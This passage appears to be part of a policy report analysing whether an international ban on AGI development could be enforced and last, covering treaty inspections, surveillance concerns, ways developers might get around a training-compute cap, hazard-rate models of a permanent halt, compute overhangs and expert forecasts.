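As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they couldn't use the attack to take territory or change the government. Other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues defend the use of force by arguing that a reckless leader might see superintelligence as a prize.

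Such threats could stop a small country, but using them against the United States or China could start a nuclear war. Between those two, the treaty would depend mainly on each believing that the other was complying and that a renewed race would be worse for both. It could therefore break down if a government wrongly suspected a secret Chinese or American project and resumed its own.

Inspections could reduce that fear. Under the draft, the council can order an inspection if a member suspects a hidden site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council can act only if all its members agree, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and each country would keep gathering its own intelligence, but the draft would still be better if countries could not vote on inspections of their own sites.

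Any member could also leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its AI chips and chipmaking machines. A great power seems unlikely to do so if it believes its vital interests are at stake. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. These would make leaving less attractive, though each military would worry that the other might use the switches in a crisis.

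### The surveillance objection

On the same panel as Hendrycks, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether he is right depends on what the ban covers and how small a dangerous project can be.

A pause limited to the largest training runs would need little surveillance of ordinary people. Such runs take tens of thousands of chips or more, in buildings that are hard to hide. Inspectors would need to watch data centres, and could begin with the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

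The draft treaty goes further by restricting research. Researchers in sensitive areas might have to install monitoring software on their work computers, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Investigators could interview them, search their files and try to lure them into fake secret projects. These measures would be seriously intrusive, but they would affect tens of thousands of people rather than whole populations, and people who work with nuclear secrets already live with similar rules. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

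Monitoring what people do with existing models would affect far more people. If a public chatbot could do AI research, inspectors would want proof that someone was checking every conversation for such research. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. Letting governments verify such scans would bring governments much closer to the private thoughts of hundreds of millions of people. Automated scanning that passed on only suspected violations would help, but people would have to trust that nobody had secretly added other subjects to the scans.

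If training methods kept improving, people could eventually train dangerous AI on home computers. This is the worst case for a ban, because monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and that doing so would certainly be morally undesirable. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research. They would accept close monitoring of a small profession now to avoid having to monitor everyone later.

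They also argue that AI development without a treaty carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade people who think superintelligence is distant, because they would see a certain loss of liberty in exchange for a speculative benefit.

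Hodak's description therefore seems exaggerated for the early years of a ban. It could become accurate if research continued in secret, AGI came to need no more computing power than a household owns, and governments kept the ban anyway.

### When a ban could hold

For a ban to work, the United States and China would both have to believe that AGI was more dangerous than giving up the race. They wouldn't have to trust each other, because inspections would give each a reason to expect the other to hold back. As in Grace's game, each could then do best by holding back too. If one government thought the risk was small, no inspection system would remove its reason to cheat.

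The ban would also have to start early enough. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that further advances could weaken it. Since then, the number of chips that inspectors would have to find has probably more than doubled, and AI has become more useful for research. A treaty adopted in 2030 might need closer monitoring to achieve the same result.

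Even a treaty that worked well would let countries keep their data centres, so they could resume development quickly. A government with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP about four months after breaking the treaty. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that made them, starting again might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can still benefit from existing AI. They think inspections and a readiness to use force would be enough to stop a rogue state.

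That may be true of most countries, but four months is little time for China or the United States to stop the other without a war. A ban that left the data centres intact could still hold for years, or even decades, if both governments kept wanting it and inspectors prevented most secret research. Dismantling the hardware would make the ban less vulnerable to a change of government in Washington or Beijing, but also much harder to negotiate.

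## Whether AI could become general despite a ban on large training runs

If governments enforced a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on training runs, as in the draft treaty, but did not restrict research, existing models or data centres, developers could still improve AI in several ways. They could invent better training methods, train small models on the outputs of stronger ones, write better software to run the models they had, or combine many narrow systems into a general service.

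### Better methods

Under a cap on FLOP, cheaper chips make a training run cheaper but no larger, so only better methods let developers get more out of it. Take a frontier run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the cap. If methods become a times as efficient each year, a capped run will match it after

ln 1,000 / ln a

years. With the common estimate of a threefold gain each year, that is about six years. But researchers measured that gain while training runs were growing quickly, and it might be much smaller if they stopped growing. At a quarter of the logarithmic rate, methods would become only 3<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.32, times as efficient each year, and the gap would take about 25 years to close.

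How long a cap stays useful therefore depends on how much progress in methods requires large runs. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original papers, how much compute each took to develop. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine took almost no compute to develop because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so developers can check them without training a whole model.

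These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on large models, so the inventors used more compute than the estimates show. But they also had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. The cap in Barnett's analysis also applies to the total compute for all the experiments in a paper. A limit on each training run would have blocked fewer innovations, since a team can learn a lot from many small runs.

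To estimate how much compute each innovation saves, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). If the old method needs C FLOP, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the factor by which compute falls. For many improvements f is about the same at every scale, but for others it rises as training runs get larger.

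The improvements that work equally well at every scale together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, or about 10% of the total gain at 2023 compute levels. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from finding a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The table gives the reconstruction for 2023, with shares on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

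| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that work at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |

Counting innovations gives a different answer from weighing them by how much they contribute, partly because a count treats the transformer as equal to a minor adjustment. A cap that blocks half of all innovations could therefore block most of the gain or very little of it.

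The transformer also shows that an invention can take little compute to develop but need large runs to deliver most of its benefit. Its inventors' experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a machine with eight chips from 2016, by Barnett's estimate, and eight H100s could repeat them in a few hours. Even a very strict cap would have let them invent it. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage is much smaller in tiny experiments, so people working under that cap would have gained far less from it.

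The height of the cap matters a great deal. The 2023 compute level in the study is about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the draft treaty, so developers under the treaty would keep the transformer's advantage. They would lose the further gains that come from larger runs, and would find it harder to recognise the next invention like the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues found that methods that suit large models made small ones perform worse. Similarly, the older rule for balancing model size against data was wrong partly because researchers derived it from models that were too small.

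The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude.

### How fast methods improve at a fixed scale

A ban would cap the size of training runs, so the most relevant measurements are of progress at a fixed amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with the best public methods and data of different years, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per run. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they increased efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

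That is well below the common estimate of three. The true rate under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could be higher, because runs of that size can benefit from methods that don't help small models. Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which AI systems write. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to models that reason before answering was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run.

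It could also be lower, because people with large computing budgets developed many of the methods that Patel and Han tested. And most of the gain came from selecting better text from roughly the same scrape of the web, which can't go on forever. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) likewise attributed most of the measured progress to data, but saw signs that true improvements in algorithms were starting to contribute more.

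The next table shows how long it would take to close a thousandfold or a millionfold gap at various rates. The millionfold gap would apply if AGI needed 1,000 times the effective compute of the frontier run.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3 times | Common estimate for pretraining | 6 years | 13 years |
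| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 9 years | 19 years |
| 1.57 times | Small models at fixed compute, 2019–2025 | 15 years | 31 years |
| 1.32 times | A quarter of the common logarithmic rate | 25 years | 50 years |

The top three rates come from periods when compute was growing, so they are probably too fast for a world with a cap. AI that does research could push the rate back up. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that automated researchers could be good at improving training data, because they can test each change by training a small model on the revised data.

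The AI Futures Project has modeled a related policy, in which the compute for both training and experiments stops growing but doesn't shrink. Its model estimates when an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, would arrive. With the settings one of the project's forecasters prefers, it arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing, and in 2039 if growth stops at the start of 2027. Stopping growth makes progress from 2027 to the automated coder about four times slower.

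Part of this delay comes from training runs staying the same size. The rest comes from slower research, since companies can't add chips for experiments. The modellers roughly estimate that methods improve about half as fast as before, on average, over the first 12 years, and that the rate gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been. If methods improved about 1.7-fold a year instead of the commonly estimated threefold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the thousandfold gap would close in about 13 years.

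The result depends heavily on when the freeze starts. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because companies have many more chips by then. The treaty's cap would cut the largest runs about a thousandfold, which is harsher than this freeze. But a cap on run size alone would also be more lenient in one way, because companies could keep buying chips and run any number of smaller experiments.

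### Distillation

In distillation, developers give a strong model, the teacher, a large set of prompts, such as exam questions or programming tasks. The teacher produces answers, often with the reasoning behind them. The developers discard the poor answers and train another model, the student, on the rest. The student gains some of the teacher's skills and is usually much cheaper to run.

The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A developer can pay for a difficult answer once and train any number of models on it.

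Distillation spreads capabilities quickly because the student model is trained on answers that a teacher model has already produced. This also makes it a poor way to surpass the best existing model, since a student that only imitates its teacher has no source of correct answers to the questions its teacher gets wrong.

A student model can match any one of its teacher models by learning from several. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) tested this on a narrow task, predicting which sentences in a document readers would pay attention to. It reports that a student with eight billion parameters, trained on the combined scores of five leading models, did as well as the best of the five. But that student remained slightly worse than the five combined, and a much smaller student lost over a third of the teachers' advantage.

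Small students may also be unable to learn what the strongest teachers can do. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) reviews several studies in which using a stronger teacher didn't improve the student or made it worse. In one, the best teacher size was roughly proportional to the student's size. If that held generally, a cap on the student would also limit what it could gain from a frontier teacher. But experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh this effect, largely because it supplies more usable training data.

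Competition between China and the United States gives some evidence on a larger scale. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, China's gap with the United States fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that open models match the closed model that started each generation in half the time it took in the previous one. The followers have repeatedly caught up with earlier leading models, but they have not taken the lead. Epoch AI reports that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023.

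One would expect this pattern if distillation mainly spreads existing capabilities, but the pattern doesn't prove that. Chinese companies also have far less computing power, which could keep them behind by itself. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies said that engineering, data and model design mattered too. As scaling01 points out, Kimi K3, which came close to the frontier in July 2026, was also by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Benchmark scores can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

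A ban on large training runs would prevent stronger teacher models from being developed but leave the existing ones. Companies could restrict access to their own models, though that has only partly worked so far. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers too, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, and nobody can recall them once they are released.

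Distillation could therefore close much of the thousandfold gap quickly. DistilBERT needed only 3% of its teacher's training compute. If a developer under the cap could distill a frontier model as efficiently, the remaining gap would be a factor of 30, which methods improving threefold a year would close in about three years. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because DistilBERT copied a small and simple model, and some estimates of the threefold gain already include distillation. Either way, the developer would have a copy of an older frontier model, made with less compute.

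A model can sometimes improve without a stronger teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes standard techniques including self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, so a model can make thousands of attempts at a problem and train on the few that succeed, without needing a teacher that knows the solution. This could make models under a cap more capable than they would otherwise be, especially if the cap counted only the final training and not the compute used for all the attempts. It works less well for jobs such as managing people, where software cannot easily recognise good answers.

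### Scaffolding and teams of agents

Scaffolding can reveal abilities that a trained model already has. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its score rose to 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning state and condensed long histories, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000.

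OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why such a change can help so much. The standard harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the older GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the earliest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

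These changes restored a memory that the models had learned to rely on in training, so it is doubtful whether developers could repeatedly get gains of this size. The underlying model also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol with the better harness scored well below Astra with the worse one, though on a different set of games. The winners of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), who used an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, credited their progress to better base models and the ability to process images. Their hand-written tools made the model play worse.

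Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, however, reports that the Strands harness, the software around the model, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Many new models bring a smaller jump. But because scores can't exceed 100%, the test can't measure the limits of what better software could do for a model. ARC Prize also cautions that the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work. Nobody knows how much unused ability remains in the models of late 2026, and under a ban people would have years to look for it.

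Developers can also run many copies of a model as a team. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the solution in about 88 hours, after sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments models read and write. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

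A cap on training wouldn't restrict a project like this, which used little compute by the standards of training. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it had a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This is about a quarter of the treaty's limit for a single training run, although reading all the messages and files would have added to the total.

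The result is weaker evidence that a team of models from capped runs could do the same. OpenAI's agents ran on an internal model that was significantly more capable than Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a newer version partway through. More copies help most when each has a small chance of success and the team can recognise a correct answer. If 10,000 independent attempts each have a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but this falls to 0.001% if each attempt has a one in a billion chance. Real agents build on one another's work, so they can do better than this, but at least one of them still has to be capable of each step.

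OpenAI's researchers also helped by moving agents to the most promising problem, giving them the solution to a related problem, and passing useful ideas between groups. A team of agents that replaced a whole company would have to make such decisions itself, usually without a program to check them.

### Narrow systems combined into a general service

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2019 report that AI could become general without anyone building a single general agent. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service performs a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Developers would keep adding services, including ones that automated parts of AI research. Eventually they could include a service for creating new services, and together they could then meet almost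 any request.

Whether such a collection counts as AGI depends on how much it can do without people. Many models can qualify together, but a company doesn't have a general intelligence just because it owns both a translation program and a chess program. The collection would have to accept a whole job, divide it up, choose the right services and combine their results, without a person doing any of these steps.

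Those gaps could persist. Suppose each job involves 20 kinds of task, and services have a 95% chance of being able to handle each kind, independently of the others. Then only 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, of jobs would need no human help. The collection of services might be extremely valuable long before it was AGI. How long the gaps lasted would depend largely on the service for creating new services. If it could fill a gap within hours, the remaining human work would soon disappear, but if people had to gather data and design tests for each new service, filling the gaps could take decades.

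A cap on individual training runs is badly suited to preventing general AI built from many narrow models. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per run, a developer could legally train a thousand narrow models with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each, using a hundred times the limit in total. However, narrow models trained separately would miss the benefits of learning from varied data. What a language model learns from one kind of text often helps it with another, which is why language models replaced many specialised programs for translation, summarising and similar tasks.

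Developers could use an existing language model to coordinate the system and handle unusual tasks, and train specialised models where it was weak. This mixture of Drexler's idea and scaffolding seems a more likely way around a cap than a collection of purely narrow services, because the language model, its broadest component, already exists.

### What a ban would need besides a cap

The most important addition to a cap is some control over research into better methods. Without it, governments would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to 10<sup>21</sup> in a little over six years, and the 16 H100s that anyone could own without monitoring under the treaty could finish a run of that size in less than a day. Slower research would give inspectors much longer before the cap had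 to fall that far. Barnett concludes that caps probably need legal rules alongside them, and Sanderson and colleagues also think oversight has to extend to research on algorithms.

Limiting the chips available for experiments would help more than limiting run size alone, and the advantage might grow over time. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so even fairly loose limits might slow research by then.

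A ban would also need rules for improving existing models. A limit on further training, such as the draft treaty's, should count the compute that teacher models use to produce training examples and that models use on attempts they later learn from. Otherwise a developer could stay under the limit by using most of the compute outside the final training run. Governments would have to stop the release of new open-weight frontier models and restrict who could collect outputs from closed ones in bulk. These rules would work better if the ban began before stronger open-weight models came out.

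Limits on running models are harder to set. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. On the assumptions above, OpenAI's 10,000 agents averaged less than 10<sup>18</sup> while writing, so the project would have stayed within the cap even if reading took ten times as much compute as writing. A limit low enough to prevent such a project would also affect ordinary businesses, which use far more compute to serve their customers. Regulators would have to look at what large groups of agents were working on, particularly whether they were doing AI research.

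Governments would also have to test systems as people use them, with their tools, memory and specialised models, and repeat the tests when the software changed. Testing each model on its own could miss a system that had become general by combining them. If the models that exist when a ban begins could already become AGI with the right software, no limit on training would prevent it, and governments would also have to restrict the use of those models.

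## When a delay becomes permanent

Whether a halt to AGI development becomes permanent depends on how likely each decade's leaders are to renew it. If the chance is 90% each time, the chance of ten renewals in a row is only 35%. If the chance of renewal rose quickly towards 100%, though, the halt might never end. Some supporters of a halt reason that if people can hold AGI back for ten years, they can keep doing so indefinitely, which ignores how the risk of failure accumulates. Opponents reason that every barrier has some chance of failing each year and so must eventually fail, but that doesn't follow if the chance shrinks fast enough.

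### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that AGI arrives at time t, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that there is still no AGI after T years is

S(T) = exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the years so far. At a steady 1% a year, it reaches 1 after a century, and e<sup>−1</sup> is about 37%. The table compares that case with cases where the rate falls or rises.

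| Hazard rate | No AGI after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 1% a year | 61% | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every 20 years | 62% | 57% | 56% | 56% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every ten years | 64% | Less than 0.0001% | Practically 0% | 0% |

If the annual rate at which AGI might arrive stays steady or rises, the accumulated hazard (the sum of that rate over time) grows without limit, and the chance of never developing AGI tends to zero. If the rate starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, the accumulated hazard never exceeds 0.02 × 20 / ln 2, or about 0.58, which leaves a 56% chance that AGI never arrives. Eventual arrival is certain only if the accumulated hazard has no limit and civilisation lasts long enough. If AGI has a steady 1% chance of arriving each year, and a collapse that would permanently end development has a steady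 0.1% chance, AGI comes first about 91% of the time.

A falling rate doesn't make a delay permanent if it falls too slowly. If the rate after t years is 1/(100 + t), it starts at 1% and keeps falling for ever, but the chance of no AGI after T years is 100/(100 + T). That is 50% after a century and 9% after a thousand years, and it approaches zero. The same happens if the rate stops falling before it reaches zero. If the rate that halves every 20 years stopped falling at 0.1%, it would reach that level after 86 years, with a 58% chance of no AGI by then, but that chance would then halve roughly every 700 years.

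If the chance of AGI arriving starts at 2% a year, people would have to halve it about every 3.7 years to be 90% confident that AGI would never arrive. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, considered a similar rate of decline in the risk of nuclear war. *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (Nye, 2022) quotes his calculation that if the chance of war is 1% this year, and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the chance of war ever happening is only 5%.

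The three cases in the table are almost indistinguishable after 50 years, so half a century without AGI would be poor evidence about whether a halt could last. Few modern bans on a technology are much older than that. Someone who thought the falling and rising cases equally likely should put the chance of never getting AGI at about 28%, half of 56%.

These rates are only illustrations, and nobody can measure the real one. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that nobody can determine which of two such estimates is right. The factors that would raise or lower the rate are easier to identify.

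### What could make the rate rise

Despite a halt, someone could build AGI in secret, or governments could abandon the halt and let someone build it openly. The hazard rate for AGI's arrival is roughly the sum of these two risks.

The risk from secret projects would grow as computing got cheaper. A treaty could ban work on better AI chips, but manufacturers would probably keep improving chips for phones and games, and a secret project might adapt those chips for AI. Better algorithms would add to the risk. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more potent over time, at least for people with the latest algorithms. He thinks this could significantly limit how long an international halt lasts.

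Even slow improvement would matter eventually. If methods got 7% more efficient each year, the effective compute of a hidden cluster would double about every ten years, but the hazard might rise less steadily. The cluster would add almost nothing to the hazard while its effective compute was far too small to produce AGI. Its contribution could then jump within a few years as it neared the required level, so a long quiet period wouldn't show that the hazard would stay low.

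The risk that governments would abandon the halt could grow too. The people who negotiated it would retire, and their successors would have less direct experience of the danger. A successful halt would also prevent the accidents that might have reminded them of it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* discusses a related worry, that the public might turn against AI safety work if a pause did economic damage and no danger appeared. The paper considers this questionable and argues that pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again later.

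### Whether unused computing power would cause a jump

A common objection to a temporary ban is that it would create an "overhang" of unused computing power. If chips kept improving at the recent rate of 1.49 times a year while developers couldn't use them for training, a dollar would buy about seven times as much computing after five years and 54 times as much after ten. Once the ban ended, developers could use all of that computing power at once. In the extreme case, AI would quickly reach the level it would have reached without the ban, and a five-year ban would have delayed AGI by much less than five years. The jump might also be more dangerous than steady progress, since researchers would have less time to study each generation of models before the next.

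A search through several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies found no clear precedent for this. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it in 1939. Drivers set a new record in 1947, but substantial progress didn't resume until 1963, when a car first took the record using a jet engine, a technology engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds rose very quickly for the next two years but didn't quite return to the pre-war trend.

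America's prohibition of alcohol is a more direct test, because the government imposed a ban and then lifted it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which is weak evidence against a sudden fall in the cost of alcohol when the ban ended. Manufacturing improved a great deal between 1920 and 1933, so alcohol could have become much cheaper, but good data on its cost don't seem to exist.

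Overhangs may be rare partly because holding back an industry often hurts its suppliers too. Jet engine makers didn't depend on a few record-breaking cars, but AI is now one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a ban on training would probably slow improvements in chips as well. When governments end a ban, they also tend to replace it with strict rules, which would spread any catch-up over a longer period.

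The missing precedent is only moderate evidence, though, because very few technologies have gone through a ban, a full repeal and rapid improvement in their main input. AI could also have an overhang without any new chips, because companies that kept their data centres to run existing models could switch them to training as soon as the ban ended. Some jump therefore seems likely after a short ban that left the hardware in place, though probably smaller than the figures of seven and 54 suggest.

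An overhang could shorten a halt or prolong it. A larger expected jump in capability would give a cheat more to gain, which would raise the chance that someone breaks the ban. But it would also give officials who thought the jump dangerous a reason to extend the ban, and each extension would increase the jump they feared.

### Whether a pause would end in an AI winter

Some opponents of a pause worry that it would last too long. The LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 30 November 2026) argues that "a pause probably equals an AI winter". An AI winter is a period when funding for AI collapses and interest fades, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s.

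The essay attributes AI progress to two forces, the long-run improvement of hardware and the recent growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. Progress looks exponential, wolajacy says, only if one ignores how much was invested. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would be hard to win back, and only the slow improvement of hardware would be left to drive progress. This is a reason to go ahead now, wolajacy argues, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to human existence.

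The first part of this is plausible. Investors have committed trillions of dollars in the expectation of better models, and a ban would prove that expectation wrong. If the ban ended, investors could return fairly quickly, but rebuilding the workforce would take longer. Students would have chosen other careers, and experienced researchers would have moved to other fields and lost some of their skills.

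The argument that an AI winter would prevent AGI forever is much weaker. Both earlier winters ended, and researchers resumed work with far better computers. If hardware keeps improving, as wolajacy expects, a restart would also become cheaper every year and eventually need no investment boom.

Katja Grace disagrees with wolajacy. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she puts a low risk on AI development not restarting for an extremely long time after a pause. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to let her put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that later generations are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She also questions why people today should trust themselves with the decision more than they trust their successors. But she admits that the opposing view seems so strange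 to her that she may be missing something.

A halt to AI development could become permanent without anyone forgetting about AI or deciding against it for good, because each generation of leaders might prefer to wait a few more decades. When the ban came up for renewal, the coalition that won it would still exist, while the industry that opposed it would be poorer and less influential. If the law required proof that a new system was safe, developers might be unable to provide it for a very long time.

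Stopping may be easier to organise than starting again. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", halting progress, from "green-lighting", approving further steps once they are safe enough. He expects rival countries to find green-lighting difficult, because inspectors might not be able to judge a new system unless the countries shared algorithms they wanted to keep secret. If governments agreed on how to stop but not on how to approve further steps, the halt could continue by default.

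wolajacy expects the hazard rate to fall a long way, while Grace expects it to stay high enough for AI development to resume. Both could be right about different periods. The rate would probably fall in the first decade or two of a well-enforced halt, as investors and researchers left and institutions became established. It would probably rise later if ordinary computing kept improving until a small group could afford to build AGI. Governments could try to prevent that rise by slowing progress in computing generally, but they would give up far more than AI.

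### Forecasts that AGI will never arrive

Most surveys of experts ask when AGI will arrive, and few of the best-known ones let respondents answer "never", but two older polls did. In 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the meeting that launched the field, polled the audience. Müller and Bostrom ran the second poll in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that survey and some of the answers from Dartmouth.

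| Date | What respondents had to date | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Machines able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 41% |
| 2006 | Understanding the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 21% |
| 2012–13 | A 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 1.2% |
| 2012–13 | A 50% chance | 4.1% |
| 2012–13 | A 90% chance | 16.5% |

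Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents when the chance of such a machine existing would reach certain levels, including 50% and 90%. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". About one in six ticked "never" for 90%, which meant they saw at least a 10% chance that such machines would never exist, not that they had ruled them out. About one in 25 ticked it for 50%, which meant they thought it at least as likely as not that such machines would never exist.

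The fall from 41% to 4.1% in six or seven years may not reflect a dramatic change of mind, because the surveys asked different people different questions. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" might include consciousness or emotion, which most professions don't obviously require. Only 31% of those invited to the later survey responded, and the largest group of respondents had attended conferences on AGI. The later answers also don't fit together well. Asked about research approaches, 17.8% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", over four times as many as ticked "never" for the 50% date.

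Forecasts in later surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey the year before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), asking about the full automation of labour instead moved the median by more than 69 years. A 50% chance by 2047 also doesn't show how the remaining 50% is split between later dates and never.

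Sceptical forecasts often concern a date or a method. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of seven events that it treats as necessary, which tends to give a small number. Yet the same procedure gives about 41% by 2100. The two figures imply that the chance of transformative AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not already arrived, averages less than 0.05% until 2043 and about 0.9% after that. TechSpot reported on a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers were judging one route, and many may expect another to work.

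None of these forecasts measures how long a halt could last. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", and an enforced worldwide ban on AI research would surely count as such a disruption. Respondents who answered "never" therefore doubted that researchers could succeed even without a ban.

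## What restraint in other technologies shows

People have held back from some technologies they could have developed, and supporters of a halt to AGI development often cite these cases as evidence that people could hold back from AGI too. The relevant cases involve technological restraint, which is a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had a strong incentive to pursue. A good precedent for preventing AGI must also meet a demanding standard, because a halt fails if anyone anywhere develops it.

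### Two collections of cases

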